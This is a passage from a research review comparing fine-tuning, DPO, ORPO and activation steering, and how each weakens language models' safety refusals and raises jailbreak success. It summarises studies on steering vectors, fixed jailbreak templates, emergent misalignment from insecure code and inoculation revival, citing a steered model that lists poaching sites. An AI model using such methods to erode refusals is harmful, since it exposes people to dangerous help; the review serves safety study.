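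The JSON vector is a cleaner test of whether steering for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken safety training, because its training pairs contain no refusals and the developer's aim is unrelated to which requests the model answers. Applying the vector still increased the number of direct harmful requests that Llama 2 answered from zero to 46.

Other results make the size of the JSON effect less certain. On a different set of harmful requests, JSON steering reduced refusals by 2 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model, according to one classifier, and by 3 to 5 points according to another. Before any steering, one classifier labelled 25 per cent of Llama 3's answers as refusals and the other labelled 86 per cent, so at least one of them must be unreliable on that model. A classifier trained mostly on ordinary prose may also mislabel answers in JSON, as Llama Guard seems to have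 mislabelled single-letter answers. Refusals fell in every model according to both classifiers, so the direction of the change is better supported than its size.

The researchers also tried two other automated attackers, PAIR and TAP, on Llama 2 with 50 of the requests. All the success rates rose:

| Attacker | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 10% | 20% | 14% |
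| TAP | 20% | 34% | 26% |

With 50 requests, these increases amount to only two to seven more successful attacks. By McNemar's test, only the rise from 20 to 34 per cent could be statistically significant, and only if steering made almost none of the requests harder to attack. These results agree with the main experiment but add little evidence.

The version of the study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 adds vectors for truthfulness and reasoning. Xiong and colleagues report that these can also weaken a model's safety, so the problem isn't limited to vectors for compliance or format. They attribute the damage largely to changes in the first few words of an answer. A later section examines this explanation.

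### When only the safety margin shrinks

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) describes a more careful attempt to reduce over-refusal, which had a less obvious drawback. Goyal and Daumé compared five steering methods on four small models. They included refusals of harmful requests among the examples for each vector, and chose the layer and strength that best separated harmless requests from harmful ones. This is closer to what a safety-conscious developer would do.

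The next table shows their results for the simplest method, which averages differences in activations. The first column of results gives the share of suspicious-looking but harmless prompts that the model answered. The other columns give the model's safety score, which is based on a guard model's ratings and is higher for safer answers.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered | Safety, direct requests | Safety, jailbreaks |
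|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Steering made all four models more useful. Safety on direct requests changed by at most 8 points, and improved for Gemma. But every model became easier to jailbreak, and Llama-3.1-8B's already low score for resisting jailbreaks fell by half. The idea of a safety margin predicts this pattern. A developer who tested only direct requests would have approved at least three of these models.

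The jailbreaks were 25 ready-made prompts that people had shared online, each combined with 100 harmful requests. An automated attack that adapted to each steered model might have succeeded even more often.

Goyal and Daumé measured a far smaller drop in safety on direct requests than Xiong and colleagues did. The refusals among their examples probably don't explain the difference, because they got similar results without those refusals. The choice of steering strength and layer seems a more likely reason, although the two studies also used different models and requests. If so, checking a few harmful requests while choosing the strength can preserve refusals of direct requests, but it doesn't protect the margin by which the model refuses them.

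The methods that reduced over-refusal most also tended to do the most damage to robustness against jailbreaks. One apparent exception was a method that trains the vector directly on the desired answers. It lowered Qwen's safety under jailbreaks by only 5 points, the smallest loss in the study. But it also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 62 to 33 per cent, so the model may have resisted jailbreaks partly because it had become less capable overall.

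### Random directions and harmless concepts

Steering vectors made for different purposes weaken refusals, so the cause might be the disturbance to the model's activations itself. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by steering models in random directions, which correspond to no concept. The test used 100 harmful requests that the models never fulfilled without steering.

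In the latest version of the paper, random steering raised the rate of harmful answers from 0 to between 1 and 13 per cent, depending on the model and the request. The first version, from September 2025, gave a range of 2 to 27 per cent, which some later discussions still repeat. In the main experiment, steering with 1,000 random vectors produced harmful answers 4.6 per cent of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. A language model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe. People who checked its work agreed with 94 per cent of its verdicts of harm, so judging errors are unlikely to account for most of the harmful answers.

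These disturbances were large. For Llama, the researchers added a vector three-quarters as long as the average activation vector at that layer. Yet the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by less than 1 per cent, so a developer running ordinary capability tests would have seen no reason to reduce the steering strength.

The researchers then repeated the experiment on Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had released for interpretable control of the model. The average rate of harmful answers was again 4.6 per cent. On one request that they studied more closely, features produced harmful answers 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random directions did. Steering with a meaningful and harmless concept was therefore no safer on average than steering in a random direction.

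Results varied widely around the average. Of the 1,000 features, 183 produced no harmful answers, while the worst produced them for 35 of the 100 requests. The paper's text gives the number of features that produced harmful answers to at least five requests as 353, but a caption gives it as 668. The most damaging features had labels such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options", which a company's style guide might cover.

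A developer can't identify the dangerous features from their labels, and may also miss them in a short test. Features that broke one kind of refusal often left others intact. If a vector makes a model answer 5 of the 100 requests, a developer who tries it on 10 of them, chosen at random, has a 58 per cent chance of seeing no harmful answer.

Korznikov and colleagues also applied the "brand identity" feature at default settings through Goodfire's hosted service, which was still open at the time. The steered model answered two harmful requests that it would normally refuse. In one answer, it wrote that it would not really write a scam email, then wrote one. In the other, it presented the harmful content as part of a story. A test that checks only for typical refusal phrases could count the first answer as safe.

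All of these tests used direct requests, so they may miss further damage to the safety margin.

### Vectors that make a model safer

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that the harm from steering depends heavily on the choice of vector, so large disturbances are not all equally harmful. They made vectors for nine traits using contrastive activation addition and tested them on six models with between 3 and 32 billion weights. They used direct requests and two simple jailbreaks, one dictating how the answer must begin and the other forbidding the usual language of refusals.

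Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Vectors for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and openness generally made models easier to jailbreak, possibly because both traits make a model more agreeable. A vector for willingness to coordinate with other AI systems unexpectedly made models harder to jailbreak. The researchers found that a vector's effect depends largely on how much it overlaps with the refusal direction.

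Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect, so steering away from sycophancy should tend to make a model harder to jailbreak, and developers have good reasons to want a less sycophantic model anyway. But a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased refusals of harmless requests as well as reducing the success of jailbreaks. A vector for self-awareness made the Qwen models refuse fewer harmless requests but left them more open to attack. In these cases, steering seems to have changed how willing the model was to refuse in general, without improving its judgement of what to refuse.

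The next table gives the average absolute change in attack success rate, in percentage points, across all nine vectors and all strengths tested. Rises and falls count equally, so the average shows how much steering affected each model's safety.

| Model | Direct requests | Dictated opening | Ban on refusal language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemma-7B | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
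| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 21 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 13 | 18 |

Changes on direct requests were small on average and usually below 15 points. In one much worse example, the self-awareness vector raised Qwen2.5-14B's rate from 4 to 42 per cent without any jailbreak. For the three larger Qwen models, average changes were about three to eight times as large under jailbreaks as on direct requests. These jailbreaks are fixed templates that take no skill to use.

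The researchers ran each test once, on only 100 harmful requests, so small differences in the table mean little. They chose the nine traits because AI safety researchers often discuss them, but few companies would build a product around a trait such as survival instinct. The study is therefore better evidence that vectors differ than it is of how a typical product's vector would behave.

Refusal is also only one part of safety. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, tests five steering methods on three models and covers nine aspects of safety, including bias, hallucination and social behaviour. It developed from an earlier benchmark, *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025). Improving one aspect often changed others substantially, a problem the paper calls entanglement. Social behaviours were the most vulnerable, getting worse by up to 76 per cent. Steering against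 hallucination shifted models' political views, by as much as 21 per cent to the right in one case and 19 per cent to the left in another.

Every method had some of these side effects, which depended on the combination of method, model and target behaviour. A developer therefore can't assume that a vector that was safe on one model will be safe on another, even if both vectors are made the same way. Goyal and Daumé found a similar problem with vectors that make a model rely more on the documents it receives. The steered models followed accurate documents more faithfully, but irrelevant or misleading ones also misled them more often.

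### Strength, layer and always-on use

Stronger steering generally weakens safety training more, until the model's writing breaks down. When Korznikov and colleagues steered Falcon3-7B in random directions, harmful answers to one request peaked at 3 per cent of attempts, then became rarer at higher strengths because the answers stopped making sense. Llama-3.1-8B reached 18 per cent, but only at the highest strength they tried, well above the strengths at which it retained its general knowledge.

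Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found the same rise and fall in Qwen3.5-27B, a much newer model. They made their main vector by fine-tuning a copy of the model on insecure code and subtracting the original's activations from the copy's. Because the code was deliberately insecure, the experiment doesn't show what a harmless vector would do. It does suggest that a low rate of harmful answers at high steering strength can mean the model is broken.

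Strengths from different studies are not comparable, so no one can name a safe strength that applies to all methods. In the compliance experiment, a strength of 1.3 is a multiplier on one kind of vector, while the random vectors were scaled to the size of the activations. The JSON method has no strength setting to turn down, because the software calculates the strength for each token.

The choice of layer also matters, but the studies only partly agree on how. Random vectors did the most damage to Llama-3.1-8B at layer 16 of 32 and much less in later layers, whereas Cao and colleagues found the strongest and most stable effects in middle to late layers. The middle layers were vulnerable in both studies, and they are also where steering often controls behaviour best. Li and colleagues, for example, chose layers by how well steering worked on harmless prompts, and in most models picked the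 middle or slightly later. Moving the vector to a safer layer may therefore stop it from steering the model as intended.

Steering at an early layer is not necessarily safe either. Of the three models steered towards JSON, Llama 3 had the highest attack success rate on direct requests, and its steering vector was added at layer 6. With only three models, this could easily be a coincidence.

Much of the risk comes from steering every request. A company that needs JSON for its order forms doesn't need the JSON vector when a customer asks an open question or when someone asks for help with a crime, but always-on steering alters the model's activations in all three cases. The developer could instead turn the vector on only for the part of the product that fills in forms. This helps as long as users can't send free text to that part. Otherwise, an attacker who notices the difference can send harmful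 requests there. A later section covers methods that decide automatically when to steer, along with other repairs.

### How far the results apply to current models

Most of the models in these studies were small and already old when the studies appeared. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the Llama 3 and Gemma models in the main experiment date from early 2024. The automated attacker could already jailbreak all three more than 70 per cent of the time, so steering could not make them much less safe. Steering might weaken a current model with stronger safety training less than it weakened these, or more, because such a model starts out safer.

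The few results for other models don't suggest that the problem has gone away. Xiong and colleagues tested the compliance vector on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, and on a version of Llama 3 with extra training to resist jailbreaks. They tried 50 harmful requests on each model.

| Model | Direct requests | Automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% → 6% | 62% → 84% |
| Llama 3 with extra training | 0% → 2% | 52% → 70% |

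The rises on direct requests were only three answers for one model and one for the other, which could be chance. Successful attacks rose by 11 and 9 out of 50, which is harder to attribute to chance. Both models held up much better on direct requests than the ordinary Llama 3 had, so newer safety training may make the damage harder to detect with simple tests but not prevent it.

Larger models are not clearly safer to steer. In the study by Li and colleagues, the larger Qwen models started with lower attack success rates, but steering changed those rates more. By contrast, larger models generally changed less in the fine-tuning experiments of Hawkins and colleagues. The Qwen models in the steering study all belong to one family from 2024, so the trend may not hold for other models.

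Steering a product requires open weights, so in practice what matters most is its effect on recent open-weight models, many of which are far larger than any in these experiments. The compliance results for gpt-oss-20b are the closest evidence so far from a vector with a harmless purpose. The researchers could not repeat the JSON test on gpt-oss-20b because the software for that method did not support the model.

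## Choosing between the routes on the evidence of direct comparisons

A developer who wants a friendlier tone or stricter JSON could often use any of the three routes, so it would help to know which one weakens safety least for the same improvement. Only a few studies have compared routes directly, and none seems to have tested all three fairly on a harmless goal.

### What a fair comparison needs

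A fair comparison starts from one model, customises it for the same goal by each route, and runs the same safety tests on versions that achieve the same benefit. Suppose SFT raises the share of answers in valid JSON from 70 to 95 per cent and ASR from 2 to 10 per cent, while steering raises valid JSON only to 78 per cent and ASR to 5 per cent. Steering has the lower ASR, but it also achieved only about a third of SFT's improvement in valid JSON, so these figures don't show which route is safer. The developer should strengthen the steering, or stop the fine-tuning earlier, until both versions produce valid JSON equally often, and then compare their ASRs.

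ASR figures from separate studies rarely meet these conditions. Kim and colleagues measured an ASR of 16.0 per cent on direct requests for Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Dolly, and Xiong and colleagues measured the same figure for Llama-2-7B with a compliance vector. The matching figures don't show that the two changes are equally harmful, because Kim and colleagues looked for typical refusal phrases, while Xiong and colleagues used a harm classifier. The two customisations also had different purposes, so there is no common measure of what each achieved.

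The choice of judge can matter more than the difference between two models. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automatic judges from earlier papers to the same answers. For one set of 520 answers from Llama 3, one judge gave an ASR of 1.9 per cent and another gave 7.7 per cent. The first judge rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3, and the second rated it as less vulnerable, while a human reader found little difference. The cutoff for counting an attack as successful also affects ASR. When a judge scored answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave an ASR of 4.6 per cent, and counting only the top score gave 1.3 per cent. Qi and colleagues counted only the top score in their fine-tuning study, so a looser cutoff would probably have raised their figures.

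Studies also differ in how many attempts they allow an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported an attack success rate of 89 per cent for its own attack and 31 per cent for a rival. For its own attack, the paper sampled 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising one, but it sampled only one answer per request for the rival.

Very large differences are more trustworthy. In the study by Wan and colleagues, one attack's success rate was at least 58 percentage points higher than another's under all eight judges. But most differences between customisation routes are much smaller.

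### Six training objectives on four subjects

The most systematic comparison so far covers different kinds of training but not steering. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with six objectives, keeping the learning rate, batch size and LoRA settings the same. Three of the objectives were SFT, DPO and ORPO. The others modify SFT:

- **KL-regularised tuning** adds a penalty to the loss when the model's predictions move away from the original model's.
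- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to some training prompts that openly asks for an unwanted behaviour. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model goes into use.
- **Conditional fine-tuning** puts a tag for "safe" or "unsafe" in front of each training prompt, and uses the tag again when the model is running.

Inoculation is easiest to understand when the training data has a known fault. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on insecure code. The added instruction tells the model that it writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful and harmless. The model can then learn to write insecure code when told to, rather than as a general habit.

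Vennemeyer and colleagues trained models on school mathematics, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity, with training budgets of 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. If a mathematics problem and its worked answer take about 200 tokens, the largest budget covers about 4,000 problems. They tested the models with harmful requests in five fixed jailbreak templates, such as one that asks for an encyclopaedia article on the harmful subject. A classifier scored the answers.

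Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the training objectives produced similar attack success rates (ASRs) at 25,000 to 50,000 tokens. With more training, ASR rose fastest with SFT and DPO and ended up lowest with ORPO. On school mathematics at 800,000 tokens, inoculation prompting reached 73.5 per cent accuracy with an ASR of 9.3 per cent, while ORPO reached 60.0 per cent accuracy with an ASR of 8.7 per cent. They recommend inoculation prompting as a practical default because it needs no extra data and reduces accuracy only slightly.

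ORPO's safety advantage is only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and its accuracy was 13.5 points lower. This comparison therefore doesn't show that ORPO is safer at the same accuracy. A fairer test would compare the ORPO model with an inoculated model trained only until it reached 60 per cent accuracy.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested for changes in personality. Using questions designed to detect Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, they measured how likely the models were to give answers typical of each trait. Long SFT on school mathematics made such answers more likely. Inoculation prompting did almost nothing to prevent this, although it seemed to help against jailbreaks. ORPO and KL-regularised tuning produced no statistically significant change at any token budget. Most of the changes appeared only at 400,000 tokens or more, and results on tests of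 gender bias, truthfulness and toxicity stayed largely stable throughout. A developer's choice would therefore depend on whether jailbreaks or personality changes mattered more.

### Problems with the ranking

The averages in the same paper don't fit the claim that SFT and DPO do the most damage. The table gives the mean ASR (%) across all five jailbreaks and all training budgets. The last column is the simple average of the other four.

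| Objective | School maths | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| Conditional | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 11.3 |
| Inoculation | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| KL-regularised | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 11.6 |

On school mathematics, SFT has the second-lowest ASR and KL-regularised tuning has the highest. Their 95% intervals, 7.3 to 9.7 and 9.9 to 13.1, don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On the other subjects, the objectives differ by at most 1.6 points, which is less than the margin of error on each figure (1.7 to 1.9 points). Apart from ORPO on school mathematics, the table gives little reason to prefer any objective to plain SFT.

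Averaging over training budgets would shrink a difference that appears only late in training, but it shouldn't reverse the order. If all the objectives started with a similar ASR and it then rose fastest with SFT, SFT should have the highest average. The paper's clearest graph of SFT and DPO reaching a higher ASR than the other objectives covers only one of the five jailbreaks, which asks the model to play a character without rules. The ranking may hold only for that jailbreak.

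Vennemeyer and colleagues also gave the objectives different data. They put unsafe answers among the rejected ones for DPO and ORPO, while plain SFT saw only answers to the task. ORPO's good result might therefore come from the unsafe examples rather than its loss. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) found that SFT and DPO both made models considerably harder to jailbreak when both had safety data, although DPO often made them less helpful. But the unsafe examples can't fully explain ORPO's result, since Vennemeyer and colleagues used them with DPO too, and it apparently gained little. To separate the effects of the data and the loss, researchers could give SFT some refusals to imitate, or give ORPO only harmless pairs.

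Using the same settings for every objective isn't entirely fair either, because a learning rate that suits SFT may be too low for ORPO. Preference methods also process two answers for each prompt. If both counted towards the token budget, ORPO trained on fewer correct solutions than SFT, which could explain why it learned less and changed less.

### How strong the KL penalty was

The poor result for KL-regularised tuning may say little about the method, because the penalty was very weak. The loss is:

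loss = task loss + λ × KL divergence from the original model

KL divergence = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the probability the model in training gives a token, q is the probability the original model gives it, and the sum covers all possible next tokens. Suppose the original model opens a reply with "Hello" 60 per cent of the time and "Thanks" 40 per cent. If training on examples that all begin with "Hello" shifts these probabilities to 90 and 10 per cent, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.23.

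Vennemeyer and colleagues set λ to 0.001, so this shift would add only 0.0002 to the loss. Learning to write "Hello" lowers the task loss by 0.41, about 1,800 times as much. A penalty this small would barely restrain the model. The high ASR is therefore less surprising, but it is also harder to attribute the model's stable personality to the penalty. The paper prints the formula with a minus sign before the penalty, which would reward moving away from the original. This is probably a typo, since the text describes a penalty.

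A larger λ might protect safety better but make the model learn the task less well. The penalty compares the two models only on the training prompts, however. If none of those prompts is harmful, the penalty protects refusals only indirectly, by discouraging large changes in general.

### What inoculation can leave behind

With inoculation prompting, the unwanted behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training instruction, a weakness that the tests in *Objective Matters* would not detect. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), narrow fine-tuning led models to identify as Hitler and to give misaligned answers to 11 per cent of test questions. Inoculation reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 2 per cent when there was no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but the rate rose to 13 per cent with some other system prompts. When the researchers used the inoculation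 instruction itself, the models identified as Hitler 90 per cent of the time.

Harmless-looking prompts can bring the behaviour back. With a different inoculation instruction, a prompt telling the model to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character increased misaligned answers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts are more likely to revive the behaviour when they produce activations similar to those from the training instruction. Similar activations were a better predictor than similar wording, so a developer can't find the risky prompts just by searching for the same phrases.

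According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), inoculation tends to be more effective when the instruction strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour in the original model, but many instructions fail to do this, possibly because the model refuses them.

These studies used training data with a deliberate fault, but the data in *Objective Matters* was harmless. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe adding requests for faults, such as logical fallacies, to half of the prompts, but they don't mention changing the answers. If the answers stayed correct, the model was learning to solve problems properly even when asked for a fallacy. That is closer to training a model to ignore bad instructions than to inoculation in the original sense, and the two may affect safety differently. A developer who tries either version should test the finished model with several system prompts, including the one the product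 will use.

### Insecure code as training data and as a vector

Cao and colleagues compared fine-tuning with steering more directly. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour far beyond the training examples. They then steered each original model with a vector derived from its fine-tuned copy, so the fine-tuned and steered versions come from the same data.

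The tests were two sets of direct harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 requests) and HEx-PHI (300). GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and the table gives the percentage that were both harmful and coherent.

| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
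| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

The steered version gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned one in all 12 comparisons. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can amplify the risk from insecure fine-tuning.

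"Amplify" may be literally accurate. At a strength of 1, the vector is as large as the average change that fine-tuning made to the activations at that layer. The main comparison used a strength of 3 and added vectors at several neighbouring layers, so the total change was probably larger still. When Cao and colleagues varied the strength on Qwen3.5-27B, a strength of 1 produced harmful answers to 1 of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, compared with 62 for the fine-tuned model. The rate of harmful answers peaked at 37.4 per cent at a strength of 2.5. This test steered a wider range of earlier layers, so it doesn't show exactly what a strength of 1 would do in the main comparison. But it suggests that the extra harm comes largely from increasing the vector's strength, and that steering at a strength of 1 may do less harm than fine-tuning.

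The scoring of harmful answers may also favour the fine-tuned models, because incoherent answers don't count as harmful. These models sometimes answered requests that had nothing to do with code by writing code. One, for example, answered a request for fake reviews with a few irrelevant lines of it. This might explain why fine-tuned Gemma and Llama appear slightly safer than the originals on StrongREJECT.

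For Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuning and steering differ by only 11 answers on StrongREJECT. Elsewhere the paper gives a rate of 33.5 per cent, not 23.3, for what appear to be the same model, layers and strength. If they are the same, the result varies more between runs than between the two methods. The differences for Qwen2.5-32B and Llama3.1-8B are much too large to dismiss this way.

A control experiment in the same paper is more relevant to accidental damage, and it gave the opposite result. Cao and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen3.5-27B with secure code, which is harmless, and found that fine-tuning weakened refusals but steering did not. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 9.9 per cent of the StrongREJECT requests and 15.0 per cent of those in HEx-PHI. The steered model gave none on either set, even with the vector at a strength of 3, and nearly all of its answers were coherent.

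This comparison covers only one model and one vector, and it did not establish that the methods were equally useful. Nobody measured whether the secure-code vector improved the model's programming. If it didn't, its safety matters little to a developer. The JSON vector that Xiong and colleagues tested did change the model's output as intended, but it also weakened refusals.

### Making a model joyful or angry

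*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared all three routes, along with prompting, on goals a developer might well have, such as making models express joy, anger or extraversion. The next table shows how well some of the methods worked on Llama-3.1-8B. The first column of results gives the share of free-form answers that expressed the intended emotion, according to GPT-4o. The other columns are scores out of 5.

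| Method | Intended emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector at two middle layers | 74.5% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Strong vector at every layer | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Prompting gave the best combination of emotion and good writing, though words such as "slightly" and "intensely" only partly controlled the emotion's intensity. Steering gave finer control, because the emotion grew steadily with the vector's strength, but the writing got worse. Varying the number of SFT training steps also controlled the intensity fairly smoothly. More DPO training had unpredictable effects on emotion and consistently harmed the writing.

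They then tested safety, truthfulness, fairness and privacy. Joy, whether it came from a vector or a prompt, made the model easier to jailbreak and more willing to help with restricted requests. In one example, a user asks where to find protected species to poach and adds a trivial restriction on how to word the answer. The original and angry models refuse, but the joyful one enthusiastically lists places where gorillas and sea turtles live. Anger made the model's language more toxic but also made it more careful with private information.

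A company that wants a cheerful shop assistant should therefore test it for jailbreaks even if it changes only the prompt. The result also suggests that some of the damage comes from the behaviour itself. A joyful model may comply with requests more readily, whichever route the developer uses to make it joyful. If so, switching routes would not remove the risk.

Giving the model a personality trait had different effects depending on the method. SFT towards neuroticism made the model easier to jailbreak, which the researchers had not expected. Steering towards agreeableness made it more likely to agree with stereotypes, and steering towards conscientiousness reduced toxicity. A prompt for openness improved its awareness of privacy.

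These results don't show which route is safest. SFT and the two-layer vector produced the intended emotion about equally often, so their safety could have been compared fairly, but the discussion of emotions and safety concentrates on vectors and prompts. The safety results for personality cover prompting, steering and SFT but leave out DPO. The researchers also found that automatic graders sometimes misread emotional answers. One joyful answer about crime in Berlin rejected a stereotype, but the grader marked it as a failure because enthusiasm about the city obscured the rejection.

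### DPO and steering with the same safety data

In the latest comparison, *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tried to make models safer. They applied DPO and three steering methods to three models, using the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe answers for each method. They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 harmless Alpaca examples and repeated the tests. The study therefore covers all three routes, but it tests SFT only as a later change that might undo the effects of the others.

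The first of the three steering methods was contrastive activation addition. The second trained a simple classifier, or probe, to separate activations for safe and unsafe answers, then steered with the resulting direction. The third, flow-based steering, trained a small neural network to move activations for unsafe answers towards those for safe ones. The table gives percentages before and after the harmless fine-tuning, averaged over the three models, and lower is better.

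| Method | ASR, role-play jailbreak | ASR, ban on refusal language | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 → 73.5 | 28.8 → 39.4 | 20.5 → 16.9 |
| DPO | 2.7 → 43.6 | 1.7 → 14.9 | 27.7 → 17.5 |
| Contrastive vector | 40.7 → 73.9 | 29.1 → 39.8 | 21.7 → 16.4 |
| Probe vector | 40.9 → 73.5 | 28.9 → 39.1 | 20.3 → 16.4 |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8 → 60.2 | 19.8 → 35.8 | 28.1 → 30.8 |

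DPO made the models far harder to jailbreak, but when Razin and colleagues used it to teach refusal, it weakened refusals instead. The data may explain the difference, since every pair here contained one safe and one unsafe answer, whereas most of their pairs contained two refusals.

Fine-tuning on harmless data then undid much of the improvement, though the effect depended heavily on the model. Among the DPO-trained models, the ASR under the role-play jailbreak rose from 6.7 to 86.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 0 to 2.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On average, DPO models were still safer than the others after fine-tuning. A developer who uses DPO for safety and SFT for the product should test safety after both.

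The two simple vectors had almost no effect, but this may be because they were too weak. Guan and colleagues scaled them to a length of 1, which is probably tiny compared with the activations and with the random vectors that Korznikov and colleagues used.

Stronger vectors did not reliably improve safety. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, a contrastive vector four times as strong, added at a middle layer, raised the ASR from 38.8 to 61.8 per cent. It also cut refusals of harmless prompts from 11.5 to 2.0 per cent. The vector pointed from unsafe answers towards safe ones, so steering, like DPO, can make a model less safe even when the developer is trying to improve safety. The safe answers may have differed from the unsafe ones in ways other than refusing, such as being more polite or helpful.

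DPO generally improved as the researchers added pairs, up to about 63,000, but more data made little difference to the two simple vectors. Flow-based steering sometimes matched or beat DPO with a small set of high-quality pairs, but it caused the most over-refusal and slightly lowered general knowledge.

Some of these experiments used only one random seed, and the jailbreaks were fixed templates that did not adapt to each model. The experiments also measured how well each route can add safety, which may have little to do with how much safety each one removes by accident.

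The capability tests raise a further doubt about *Objective Matters*. The three unmodified models, which included Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Vennemeyer and colleagues trained, averaged 78.8 per cent on the same school mathematics problems. That is higher than either the inoculated model or the ORPO model at 800,000 tokens. The studies may have scored answers differently, and the average also covers a smaller and a larger model. But the fine-tuned models may have gained no accuracy, in which case no benefit offset the loss of safety.

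Combining routes complicates the choice further. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examines a method that applies a steering vector during fine-tuning to stop the model from picking up an unwanted trait. Earlier researchers had favoured this method because it preserves the model's abilities, but they had not tested its effect on refusals.

### Choosing a route in practice

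The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of the three routes. A developer can instead compare them for one product by setting a target score on the product's own task, using each available route to make a version that reaches it, and running the same safety tests on every version. Prompting belongs in the comparison too, since it sometimes works best and needs no change to the weights or direct change to the activations.

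The practical differences between the routes are clearer than the differences in safety. The table below covers both. "Typical damage" means damage from customisation with harmless aims, and the last column rates how well the evidence supports the damage entry.

| Route | Reversibility | Control of strength | Data needed | Typical damage | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Remove the LoRA matrices if kept separate, or reload the original weights | Fairly smooth, through training steps and learning rate | From dozens to thousands of example answers | Often fewer refusals, especially under jailbreaks; varies by model and language | Good: many studies, including an audit of medical and legal models, but results conflict |
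| DPO | As for SFT | Unpredictable in the one test on emotions | Pairs of answers; more pairs generally help | Can weaken refusals, even when the aim is to strengthen them | Moderate: sound theory and controlled tests, but few with harmless pairs |
| ORPO | As for SFT | Little evidence | Pairs of answers | Unclear; lowest ASR on school maths, with lower accuracy | Weak: one comparison, in which ORPO saw unsafe examples |
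| Activation steering | Set the strength to zero, even for a single request | Smooth, but strong steering spoils the writing | Often a few hundred contrasting examples or fewer | Ranges from none to severe, depending on the vector; often worse under jailbreaks | Moderate: several studies, mostly of small or older models |

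## How the first words of an answer and the activations behind them explain the loss

Harmless fine-tuning, preference optimisation and steering can all weaken refusals, so researchers have looked for a common cause. One possible explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, where a small disturbance can undo it. Another is that customisation moves the activations behind those words for harmful requests closer to the activations for harmless ones.

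### Safety training a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes a model's first few output tokens. They call this shallow alignment. A model that opens with a refusal usually continues refusing, but if something makes it open differently, its safety training does little to stop it from complying in the tokens that follow.

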